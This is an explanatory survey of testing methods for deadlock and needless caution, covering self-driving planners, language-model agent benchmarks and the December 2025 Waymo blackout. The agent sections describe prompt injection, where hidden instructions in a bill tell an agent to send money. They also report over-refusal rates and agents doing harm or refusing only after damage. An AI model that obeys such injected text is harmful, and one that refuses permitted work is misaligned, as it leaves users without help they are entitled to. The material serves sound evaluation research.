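STCLocker, the tool that Cheng and colleagues built, searches directly for deadlocks between self-driving cars. Each scenario gives every car a starting point, a destination and a departure time. STCLocker runs the scenario and checks for a deadlock. If it finds none, it scores how close the cars came to deadlocking. It keeps the scenario for further changes if this score is better than that of the scenario it was modified from.

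The oracle has only the cars' positions and movements to work with, not the decisions inside the driving software. From these it has to infer the arrows between waiting cars, which make up the *wait-for graph*. It draws an arrow from car A to car B if two conditions hold:

- **A is stationary.** Its speed has stayed below a tiny threshold, such as 0.01 m/s, for five seconds.
- **The predicted paths conflict.** The path A was about to take just before it stopped overlaps B's predicted path in both space and time.

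The predictions come from a Kalman filter, which estimates an object's motion from past measurements. The oracle then checks for a closed loop. An ordinary queue has none, because the car in front isn't waiting for the car behind.

The score for a run without a deadlock has a spatial and a temporal part, and lower is better for both. The spatial score measures how often the cars' paths cross:

spatial score = 1 − (number of crossing points) / (number of path segments).

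Overlaps within the same lane don't count, because a car that follows another is not competing with it for the road ahead.

The temporal score measures how nearly two cars meet at a crossing point, and how slowly they are moving there. For cars A and B, which reach the point at times *t* and with speeds *v*, STCLocker computes

|*t*_A − *t*_B| + *v*_A + *v*_B.

For each pair and crossing point, the temporal score adds the difference in arrival times to the two speeds. It then takes the lowest sum and scales it to between 0 and 1. Suppose A reaches the point after 12 seconds at 5 m/s, and B after 18 seconds at 4 m/s. The sum is 6 + 5 + 4 = 15. If they arrived together at 1 m/s each, it would be 2. The sum only has to rank scenarios, so it doesn't matter that adding seconds to metres per second has no physical meaning. The overall score is the average of the spatial and temporal scores.

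STCLocker then changes the start times or the routes. To change the timing, it picks a crossing point and shifts each car's start by half the gap between their arrivals. In the example, A would start three seconds later and B three seconds earlier, so both should arrive after 15 seconds. If B starts at time zero, it cannot start earlier, and a gap of three seconds remains.

If no paths cross, STCLocker changes the routes instead. It may also change them when paths cross, and is more likely to if the scenario scored badly. It generates several random routes for a new car, estimates how often each would cross the existing cars' routes, and adds the car with the route that has the highest estimate. If the scenario already has the maximum number of cars, about six, it removes some first.

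### What the search found

Cheng and colleagues ran STCLocker in the CARLA simulator on two driving systems, Roach and OpenCDA. Roach uses a learned model to turn information about its surroundings into driving commands. OpenCDA has separate modules for its tasks and lets cars communicate and cooperate. Both systems received perfect information from the simulator, so no deadlock resulted from a car failing to detect another car.

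The road layouts were a four-way intersection, a T-junction, a roundabout and a motorway merge. Each run lasted two hours, and the team averaged the results of five runs. They gave STCLocker's oracle to both comparison methods, then checked the reported deadlocks by watching the recordings. The table shows the sum of the averages for the four layouts.

| Method | Roach: detected | Roach: confirmed | OpenCDA: detected | OpenCDA: confirmed | Both: detected | Both: confirmed |
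|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios | 7.6 | 5.4 | 38.0 | 21.8 | 45.6 | 27.2 |
| DoppelTest | 6.2 | 5.0 | 52.6 | 29.2 | 58.8 | 34.2 |
| STCLocker | 65.4 | 46.4 | 122.8 | 48.2 | 188.2 | 94.6 |

STCLocker found the most deadlocks on both systems, before and after human review. Its lead was very large on Roach. On OpenCDA, the review reduced its lead considerably, and at the motorway merge it had 19.6 confirmed deadlocks, not far above DoppelTest's 16.2.

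The review also changes the comparison between the two driving systems. Their confirmed deadlock totals, 46.4 and 48.2, are almost equal, so most of the difference in detected deadlocks consists of false alarms. Cheng and colleagues relied on the detected deadlocks when they concluded that Roach cooperates better than OpenCDA and suggested that OpenCDA's cooperation rules may not generalise well.

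Communication did not prevent deadlock, though. In one motorway merge, an OpenCDA car slowed down to join a platoon, a group of cars that drive together. The platoon's lead car slowed down to avoid it, and both cars stopped.

Removing parts of STCLocker's search one at a time showed which ones mattered. When STCLocker chose scenarios and changes at random instead of by score, detections fell from 65.4 to 18.8 on Roach and from 122.8 to 55.2 on OpenCDA. Removing the changes to start times reduced detections more than removing the changes to routes. A tester with little time could therefore start with existing junction scenarios and make the cars arrive at the same time.

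These numbers don't measure how often deadlock occurs in traffic, because STCLocker concentrates on scenarios that have already come close to deadlock. A scenario took 71 seconds on average, so a two-hour run had time for about 100. At the motorway merge, the oracle reported 50.6 deadlocks per run with OpenCDA, or about one in every two scenarios, but that doesn't mean half of all merges in traffic would deadlock.

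### What to do with false alarms

Cheng and colleagues also replaced the wait-for graph with a plain timer that reports any car that stays still too long. The table shows the share of reported deadlocks that people confirmed.

| Oracle | Roach | OpenCDA |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck timer | 46% | 20% |
| Wait-for graph | 68% | 40% |

With OpenCDA, a reviewer would have to watch about five recordings flagged by the timer to confirm one deadlock, compared with two or three flagged by the graph. The graph is still not accurate enough to justify failing a system without review.

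A false alarm can have several causes. The cars may have been about to set off again, since five seconds is a short wait at a junction. The prediction that their paths conflicted may have been wrong. Or a car may have been stuck for some other reason. Cheng and colleagues note that cars could get stuck at the roundabout without finding a way to continue, which is not a deadlock but still leaves the passenger stranded.

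Testers can sort these cases by letting the simulation run until the deadline for clearing the junction. If every car clears it in time, they can dismiss the alarm. Otherwise the run fails the mission requirement, whether or not the graph contains a loop, and testers can use the graph to help explain why.

The deadline also catches deadlocks that the graph misses. The graph includes only cars that run the software under test, so it cannot show a loop that passes through any other vehicle. It also misses two cars that creep towards each other at two centimetres a second, because they never count as stationary.

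### Harmless objects that stop a planner

A car can also get stuck with no other car involved. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for harmless objects that make a car give up its trip. Their tool, PlanFuzz, tests the planner, the part of the driving software that decides whether to continue, stop or change lanes. It places objects such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles and pedestrians around the car, and moves them until the planner makes a needlessly cautious decision.

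To let the oracle detect needless caution, Wan and colleagues define *planning invariants*. Each invariant combines a driving situation, limits on the surrounding objects, and a decision that the planner must keep to while the objects stay within those limits. For example, if a car is following its lane and every static object is outside the lane, the car must not stop. PlanFuzz generates only objects that respect the limits, so any stop is a fault.

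One fault was in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Apollo kept a buffer of 0.4 metres between the car and any static obstacle. If a lane is 2.7 metres wide and a box stands just outside each edge, the buffers leave 1.9 metres, but Apollo's default width for the car is 2.11 metres. The planner treats the lane as blocked and the car stops permanently, although the lane is empty and the car would fit with nearly 30 centimetres on each side.

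Another fault appeared at stop signs. Apollo keeps a list of road users that arrived before it and lets them go first. A bicycle parked beside the road could get onto this list, and the car would then wait forever for the bicycle to leave.

A planner usually outputs only "go" or "stop", which doesn't show how close it came to stopping. PlanFuzz therefore monitors comparisons inside the planner's code, such as the one between the lane's free width and the car's width. As a box moves closer, the difference between the two shrinks before the decision changes, so the search can use it to move the box in the right direction. With this guidance, PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a fault, compared with 208 seconds without it. A general-purpose tool that altered the planner's inputs without any of this information found none of the faults in 24 hours.

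PlanFuzz found nine faults in three planners: two versions of Apollo and one of Autoware, another open-source system. Eight of the faults could keep a car from its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently. The ninth caused an emergency stop. The researchers checked each fault by hand and found no false alarms.

Wan and colleagues present these faults as weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, but they can also occur without one, since boxes and bicycles end up beside roads anyway. The method's main limits are that it needs the planner's source code and that its invariants cover only objects that clearly don't matter, so it would not report a planner that fails to proceed because a box sticks five centimetres into a wide lane.

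Later work has found more faults of this kind. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) checked each run of a newer version of Apollo for collisions, immobility and failure to complete the mission. It found 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 tests and traced them to 15 root causes. Patching four of the causes made those problems disappear. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed.

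### Impossible tests and lenient oracles

PlanFuzz avoids blaming a car for a stop that it had to make. According to Li and colleagues, many other methods can fail a car for something that no car could have avoided, an error they call *false rejection*. They cite an analysis of AV-Fuzzer, a tool that searches for collisions, in which the surrounding scripted vehicles were responsible for 151 of 192 accidents.

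The opposite error is false acceptance, in which a bad car passes because the oracle is lenient or the test is easy. Besides cars that never move, Li and colleagues describe one that always gives way at an empty junction. Such a car may pass its safety tests while frustrating passengers and holding up traffic.

In tests by Liu and colleagues, Autoware passed a test case if it had no collision in three runs. It passed every case of one kind, in which a pedestrian uses a crossing, but in 71% of them it waited several seconds after the pedestrian had gone. The passes alone would not have shown this caution, which Liu and colleagues recorded separately.

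### Autopilots that fail the easier test

Testers often try to save time by concentrating on the hardest cases. This works only if a car that passes a hard test would also pass easier ones, a property that Li and colleagues call *rationality*. They tested eight autopilots, four modular and four end-to-end, and found that five lacked it.

Some of these failures were collisions, but others were needless waits. In tests of merging at a yield sign, Apollo waited in 12.7% of cases although conditions were right for it to go. In lane-change tests, Autoware, MILE and Transfuser failed to make progress from any starting state, however much room they had. LMDrive merged ahead of a car that was 35 metres from the merge point. When the researchers added a second car ten metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for the traffic to pass, although the extra car should have made no difference.

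Testers also tend to assume that a car that completes a run successfully would also succeed if it started from any state along the way. For example, if a car brakes safely from 30 m/s, it should also brake safely when it starts at 27.5 m/s from the point where it had slowed to that speed. Li and colleagues call this *determinacy*. None of the eight autopilots had it when accelerating, and only one had it when braking. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it started at 27.5 m/s than when it had slowed to that speed from 30 m/s.

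Acceleration matters more for deadlock, because a car has to accelerate to get through a junction. In one test, the autopilot built into CARLA started 11 metres from a crossing point and got through ahead of another vehicle. A second test started from a state the car had passed through in the first, 2.7 metres further on. This time the car accelerated less and the other vehicle hit it.

A deadlock test must include easy cases as well as hard ones, because a car that drives through a tight gap may still wait at a wide one. Similarly, a car that gets through a junction after driving up to it may get stuck if the test starts with the car already at the line.

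### Was there a safe way through?

To avoid wrongly failing a system in a deadlock test, the tester has to show that it could have moved safely. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) left out situations with no safe course of action, as did the critical tests of the end-to-end autopilots. Because waiting is often a safe course of action, a deadlock test needs situations with a safe way across.

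Suppose a car is stopped at the line of a junction and must travel 16 metres to clear the cross traffic. It can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 4 m/s².

- Covering 16 metres from a standstill takes four seconds, and the car is then moving at 8 m/s.
- If cross traffic approaches at 14 m/s, it travels 56 metres in those four seconds. The nearest vehicle must therefore be at least that far away.
- Stopping from 8 m/s takes another 8 metres, so the road beyond the junction must be clear for at least that distance.

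If the nearest vehicle is 40 metres away, this car should wait. If that vehicle is 80 metres away and the exit is clear, the car could go, even allowing some time for it to react. Missing one such gap may be reasonable caution, but a car that misses every one until its deadline has failed.

The calculation is different when several self-driving cars are waiting for one another, because none of them is approaching. A tester can load the positions in which the cars got stuck, hold all but one still, and use a simple script to drive the remaining car slowly along its route. If it gets across without a collision, and the others can then follow in turn, the cars had a safe way out.

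If no order works, perhaps because two cars have stopped nose to nose in a narrow street, the cars may have had a way out earlier. The tester then has to search the recording for the last point at which one of them could have given way. The cars should follow their recorded movements up to that point and a script afterwards. Restarting the autopilots there could give a misleading result, because a nondeterministic autopilot may not behave as it did in the original run.

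False acceptance needs a different check. If one car reaches the junction 20 seconds before the other, both will cross, but the run won't show whether they can deadlock. The tester should count a run as a deadlock test only if the cars competed for the same space, for example by arriving within two seconds of each other. The arrival times that STCLocker uses for its temporal score would work for this check.

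Even a suitable scenario may need several runs to produce a deadlock. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated 6,158 generated scenarios with Apollo and found 187 in which a collision happened in some runs but not in others. In one example, the car avoided the collision in 16 of 20 runs. Apollo's planner always gives the same output for the same input, but small differences in when the other modules send their messages change its input. Deadlocks also depend on timing, so they probably vary from run to run too, and one run without a deadlock does not show that the scenario can't cause one.

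### How many runs without a deadlock are enough

Suppose a system completes *n* test runs without a deadlock. If the chance of a deadlock in each run is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996.

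For *n* = 300, the exact bound is 0.994% and the approximation gives 1%. If deadlocks happened in 1% of runs, a tester would have about a 4.9% chance of seeing none in 300. A fleet that goes through 10,000 such situations a day could therefore deadlock nearly 100 times a day without contradicting the test result.

Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean runs. At STCLocker's 71 seconds per scenario, one machine would need about 248 days. Also, if the 300th run ends in a deadlock and the developers fix the cause, they cannot count the other 299 as clean runs of the new version.

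The bound also assumes that the oracle detects every deadlock. If it detects only 80% of them, 300 runs without an alarm give a bound of 1.25% instead of 1%.

Repeating scenarios breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose a tester draws 30 scenarios at random and runs each ten times. If 5% of all scenarios always end in deadlock, the chance of missing them all is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, and the repeats don't reduce it. With 300 different scenarios, the chance would be about one in five million. Repeats can help find faults that depend on small timing differences, but when every repeat gives the same result, the tester has only 30 independent results and a bound of about 10%.

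Scenarios that look different can also be repeats. Li and colleagues report that 52 of the 330 scenarios in a DoppelTest experiment ended in accidents, but only four of these were distinct cases. The rest differed only in objects that did not affect how the car should drive.

Hand-picked scenarios violate the other assumption, that the runs are representative. If a tester picks 300 quiet junctions in daylight, the bound doesn't apply to busy junctions at night. If the tester picks only difficult junctions, finding no deadlocks is more reassuring, but the runs still don't give a rate for ordinary traffic. To get a valid bound, the tester has to choose the population the rate should describe, such as all junction crossings in the taxi's operational design domain, and draw scenarios from it at random.

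Random sampling spends most runs on situations where nothing could go wrong. *Importance sampling* makes the difficult situations more common in the test, then corrects the estimate for this. Suppose two cars arrive almost together in 1% of real crossings, but the tester makes this happen in 50% of runs. Each deadlock in such a run then counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a deadlock. Ten such deadlocks in 1,000 runs give an estimated rate of 0.2 per 1,000 crossings, or one in 5,000.

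Liu and colleagues used this method to estimate Autoware's crash rate in simulated city traffic at about three per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. It works only if the tester knows how common each situation is both in traffic and in the test. STCLocker chooses scenarios by their scores and doesn't provide these probabilities, so its 188.2 detections cannot be converted into a rate. A developer who wants to find deadlocks and also estimate how often they happen should run a directed search for the first and a separate random or weighted sample for the second.

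## Testing language-model agents for safe but useless behaviour

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a mailbox, a web browser or a command line. Many tests of these agents count harmful actions, such as leaking a password or deleting the wrong files. An agent that refuses every request, or whose safety filter blocks every tool call, takes no harmful actions, so it gets a perfect score on these tests even though it is useless.

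### The three measures in AgentDojo

An early approach was to test agents on ordinary tasks as well as under attack. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill that contains hidden instructions to send money to the attacker.

The benchmark has 97 user tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking software. Pairing them with attackers' goals gives 629 security cases. After each run, a program checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded. There are three measures:

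- **Benign utility:** the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack:** the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- **Targeted attack success rate:** the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

Here are the results for three imaginary agents, assuming that every user task requires an answer or a change to the data:

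| Measure | Does nothing | Obeys every instruction it reads | Ideal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign utility | 0/97 = 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Utility under attack | 0/629 = 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Targeted attack success rate | 0/629 = 0% | 100% | 0% |

An agent that does nothing scores as well as the ideal agent on attack success alone. Utility under attack distinguishes these two, but the obedient agent, which completes every user task and also carries out the attacker's instructions, scores the same as the ideal agent on that measure. All three measures are needed to tell the agents apart.

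The measures also show whether a defence makes the agent less useful. One defence that Debenedetti and colleagues tested stops the agent whenever a detector finds a suspected injection. It raised so many false alarms that benign utility fell significantly. Another makes the agent choose its tools before it reads any untrusted material. An agent that has chosen only a tool for reading email can't send any, and this defence cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. But in 17% of the security cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack. A stricter filter could stop those attacks too by allowing no tools at all, but the agent would then behave like the one in the first column.

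ToolEmu (Ruan and colleagues, 2024) scores safety and helpfulness separately, so an agent that does nothing should score well for safety and badly for helpfulness. The risk comes from vague instructions, such as "delete the old files", rather than from an attacker. A language model simulates the tools, so testers don't have to build them, and a language model also scores the runs. Debenedetti and colleagues object that a prompt injection might fool the simulator or the scorer as well as the agent, so AgentDojo uses ordinary code instead.

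Newer benchmarks can do better than τ-bench at rejecting an inactive agent. In *MultiVerse* (2026), such an agent passes none of the 397 tasks.

### Measuring over-refusal

An agent *over-refuses* when it declines a task that it has permission to do. Easy tasks seldom reveal this, because nothing about them looks dangerous. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, therefore wrote tasks in groups of four that share the same tools and steps. If the shared work is deleting files, a group might look like this:

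| | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks routine** | Delete duplicate sales reports | Tidy a folder that a court has ordered the company to keep |
| **Looks risky** | Delete customer records after their retention period, with approval on file | Delete records to hide a fraud |

The agent may have to search the files for the approval or the court order. A model that reacts only to alarming words will refuse to delete the customer records but will tidy the folder.

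Yang and colleagues tested 17 systems on 1,000 such groups. A language model scored each run separately for helpfulness and safety, both from 0 to 3, and a score of at least 2 counted as a pass. The table shows the two kinds of task whose appearance is misleading.

| System | Completed permitted tasks that look risky | Stayed safe on forbidden tasks that look routine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
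| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6% | 78.7% |

Kimi K3 was as safe as GPT-5.5 and completed twice as many of the permitted tasks. Many of GPT-5.5's failures were therefore not necessary for that level of safety.

The benchmark also has a pooled helpfulness score, which is easy to misread because it covers all four kinds of task, and a refusal can count as correct on the two forbidden kinds. An agent that refused everything could therefore score about 50%, close to the uncensored Qwen model's 51.4% and not far below GPT-5.5's 65.9%. Results on the permitted tasks alone are a better measure of over-refusal.

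Adding a filter can make over-refusal worse. Yang and colleagues tried GuardAgent, which writes a program to check the agent's tool calls. With it, GPT-5.5 completed only 18.2% of the risky-looking permitted tasks, while its safety on the forbidden ones rose from 99.5% to 99.9%. They also trained a small model to correct the agent's reasoning before each action. This raised completion to 57.8% and left safety on the disguised forbidden tasks unchanged, but GPT-5.5's safety across all four kinds of task fell by 3.9 percentage points.

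Longer conversations give an agent more chances to make either mistake. In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations averaging 14.7 turns, in which a user may change the request, claim to have approval or keep pressing after a refusal. They sorted the runs into five outcomes: safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion, over-refusal, and indeterminate, for runs where something such as a broken tool prevented a result.

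| Model | Unsafe completion | Completion of harmless tasks | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 94% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 72% | 17% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 97% | 10% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 61% | 33% |

Mistral Large 3 had the highest rates of both unsafe completion and over-refusal among the 13 models, so a model that refuses often isn't necessarily safe. Llama's completion and over-refusal rates add up to 107%, which is impossible if both are shares of the same runs, so small differences in this table may not be reliable.

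The length of the test also affected the results. When Asif and colleagues allowed GPT-4o only one turn, it completed 5% of the unsafe tasks, compared with 22% over the full conversation. A test that ends early can make an agent look safe because the agent hasn't had time to do anything wrong.

### Over-refusal in system cards

AI developers now report over-refusal in system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety tests. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refuses more. By contrast, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

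A new model can also improve in both safety and usefulness. *GPT 6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card, reports that in higher-risk scenarios GPT-6 Astra does more of the safe tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses more of the unsafe ones.

An over-refusal rate depends heavily on which questions are asked. In June 2026, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on harmless prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions in its tests. Both findings can be true because they cover different subjects, and a biologist choosing a model would need the second.

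Refusals also complicate ordinary capability scores. When Fable 5 declined a question, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer instead. Vals AI published one set of scores that included these substitute answers, which measures the whole service a customer gets. It published another that counted every refusal as a failure, which measures Fable 5 alone.

### Separating inability from restraint

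A weak agent can also look safe because it tries to do something harmful and fails. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. They suggest that weaker models often accepted the attacker's instructions but couldn't carry them out. An agent that is safe only for this reason may become unsafe when its model is upgraded.

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in agents that operate a phone. Suppose a user asks for a song and the app requires a paid subscription. A safe agent asks the user before paying, and an unsafe one taps "subscribe". A third agent taps an empty part of the screen, which spends no money but doesn't show any judgment.

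The team collected 700 such moments from real phone use and asked eight agents for their next action. The main results cover the 684 moments that a program could score.

| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | No useful action | Harmless in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 89.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 92.1% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 58.5% |
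| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 90.5% |

AutoGLM chose the safe action less than a third as often as Gemini, but a tester who counted only harm would rate AutoGLM slightly safer. Useless actions became more common when the researchers removed the screenshot, which supports reading them as a sign of inability.

Another method leaves out runs in which the agent achieved nothing. In *SABER*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 716 tasks in realistic software projects. They classed a run as "incapable" if the agent failed harmlessly or refused even though a safe way to do the task existed, and calculated the harm rate over the remaining runs.

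Without the incapable runs, DeepSeek-V3 and MiniMax-M2.5 have almost the same harm rates, 72.4% and 73.7%. Across all runs, the rates are about 54% and 69%. DeepSeek-V3 looks much safer on that measure mainly because 26.1% of its runs were incapable, compared with 6.1% of MiniMax-M2.5's.

The correction doesn't detect an agent that refuses everything. Some of the tasks justify a refusal, and those refusals stay in the calculation, so the agent's harm rate would be 0%. Only its high rate of incapable runs would reveal the problem. Hu and colleagues report both rates, and a reader needs both. Their "incapable" class also mixes agents that couldn't do a task with agents that wouldn't, which are problems developers would have to fix differently.

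To tell whether an agent is unable or unwilling to do a task, testers can check whether it does similar work when nothing about it looks dangerous. In AgentBoundary, an agent that deletes the duplicate reports but not the customer records is probably able but unwilling to delete the records. SmolLM3-3B passed only 2.6% of all tasks on helpfulness, so its failures are little evidence of caution. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, also includes harmless versions of its tasks. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports refusals on each version separately from how well the agent did when it didn't refuse.

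To check whether an agent resists prompt injection or just can't do what the attacker wants, testers can give it the attacker's task as an ordinary request. AgentDojo includes this check, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Suppose attacks succeed against agent A in 10% of cases and against agent B in 25%, but A can complete only 20% of the attackers' tasks when a user asks for them, while B can complete 90%. The attack success rate is then 50% of the direct-request rate for A and about 28% for B. So although B is more dangerous today, A is less resistant to attack. This comparison fails if an agent refuses the direct request because it looks suspicious, so testers should also try harmless tasks with the same steps.

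The agent's own explanation can help, but testers have to read it carefully. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal only if the model declines because the request is harmful or not allowed, so a statement about ability, such as "I can't access your bank account", doesn't count. Some models say they can't perform an action and then explain how to do it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) points out that if an error message or an empty account prevents the harm, testers can't attribute the safe result to the model's reasoning.

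### Deadlock among several agents

Language-model agents can also deadlock in the strict sense. Suppose one coding agent has locked a file and is waiting for the test server, while another is using the server and waiting for the file. Neither agent will finish, although neither has refused anything or done any harm.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language-model agents for safe but useless behaviour using the dining philosophers problem, a classic in computer science. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left, each holds one fork and waits for a neighbour to release the other.

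In the experiment, a copy of the same language model played each philosopher. At every step it could pick up the left fork, pick up the right fork, put down what it held, or wait. A philosopher with both forks ate and then released them. Each run lasted up to 30 steps, and each condition had 20 or 30 runs. The table shows how often the runs ended in deadlock when the philosophers could not talk.

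| Model | All philosophers act at once | They act one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random moves | 13% | 0% |

When all the agents acted at once, random moves did better than any of the models, although GPT-5.2's result was too close to that of random moves to tell them apart. Identical models tend to make the same choice at the same moment, which produces the circular wait, but random moves break this symmetry.

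Claude's 60% deadlock rate in the easier, one-at-a-time condition has a different cause. In the deadlocked runs, it chose to wait in about 36% of its moves, and most of those runs reached the time limit. Hasan and BusiReddyGari count a timeout as a deadlock, but these runs stalled without a circular wait. Their other criterion is also broad, because it counts a run as a deadlock as soon as every fork is in use and nobody can eat, even though a philosopher could still put a fork down at the next step.

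The researchers then changed the rules for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most.

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step, whole group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Instruction to consider what the others will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Instruction to wait a turn or two at random | 0% | 0.28 |
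| Instruction on which fork to take first | 0% | 0.73 |

Communication therefore helped only when the philosophers could reply to one another before committing. With a single round, they all announced their plans and could not change them. Three rounds solved the problem but needed four to five times as many calls to the model.

The fork instruction used fewer resources and worked better. It told even-numbered philosophers to pick up the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. Some neighbours then reach for the same fork first, and whoever misses it holds no fork that anyone else could be waiting for. This breaks the circular wait, as a fixed order of lanes does at a junction. Waiting at random also prevented deadlock, but the group ate much less, and a test that checked only for deadlock would have missed that drop.

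Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the rules around the model determine whether it deadlocks, not the model's capability. The evidence for Gemini is strong, but the five models' deadlock rates ranged from 25% to 90% under the same rules, so the choice of model also seems to matter. Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried the message and instruction changes only on Gemini, and 20 runs without a deadlock are consistent with a true deadlock rate of up to 16%. Developers who use newer models would have to repeat the test with their own agents and shared resources.

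### Where the comparison with vehicles breaks down

Refusing is a much better fallback for a software agent than stopping is for a car, because a car that stops in a traffic lane is an obstacle. An agent that declines to delete some files usually leaves everything as it was, and the user can do the job by hand or ask again.

Refusing isn't always harmless. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that a refusal leaves the user without help, and that the safe course is usually to do the task within the agent's permissions. Many of SABER's tasks are like this. In one group, the user's request is legitimate and nobody is attacking, but the agent can choose between a careful method and a destructive shortcut. The models did harm in 68.3% of these runs, excluding the incapable ones. Refusing would have prevented the harm, but it would have been the wrong response wherever the careful method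 was available.

The point at which an agent stops also matters. If it halts halfway through moving a customer database, it may leave some records in the old system and some in the new one. Hu and colleagues found that 9.0% of Claude Opus 4.6's harmful runs were "late refusals", in which the agent recognised the danger only after doing the damage. A tester should therefore check what state a refusal leaves the user's files in, just as a vehicle tester checks where a car has stopped.

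The other difference concerns the mission. A request to drive to the station is almost always legitimate, but a user can ask a software agent to commit fraud. A requirement to complete every request would then demand harm. The mission requirement should apply only while the agent has permission, in the same way that a car's applies only inside its operational design domain. With a ten-minute deadline, it becomes

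□((request ∧ □[0, 10] permitted) → ◇[0, 10] done).

A separate safety requirement forbids any action the agent does not currently have permission to take. Asif and colleagues include cases where permission lapses partway through a task, for example when an approval expires.

As with a car's deadlines, the trigger must not depend on the system under test. The oracle should use the written policy and the state of the system to determine what is permitted. Otherwise, an agent could pass both requirements by classifying every request as forbidden.

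## Finding missing requirements from failures in service

Some missing requirements are discovered only when a system fails in service. Developers can go through the failure step by step and check whether the system broke any requirement. If it broke none and the outcome was still unacceptable, a requirement is missing. A blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed several missing requirements in one evening.

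### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 customers, nearly a third of the city. According to Smart Cities Dive, the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later. Traffic signals went dark across a wide area. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state regulator that 829 of its driverless taxis operated there at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

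Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's blog post about the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it could go, and wait at the junction for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment.

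According to the company's filing, the trouble started at about 5 p.m., when requests began arriving faster than staff could handle them. The city's records, in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), include an earlier incident. The table combines the two accounts.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
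| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual level, and some cars stay at dark junctions |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold about the car on Grant Avenue |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and tells cars to park or return to their depots |
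| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of driverless cars than at any other time that day |

Waymo's fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of them. A company spokesperson told KQED that staff or tow trucks working for Waymo retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). The city documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars.

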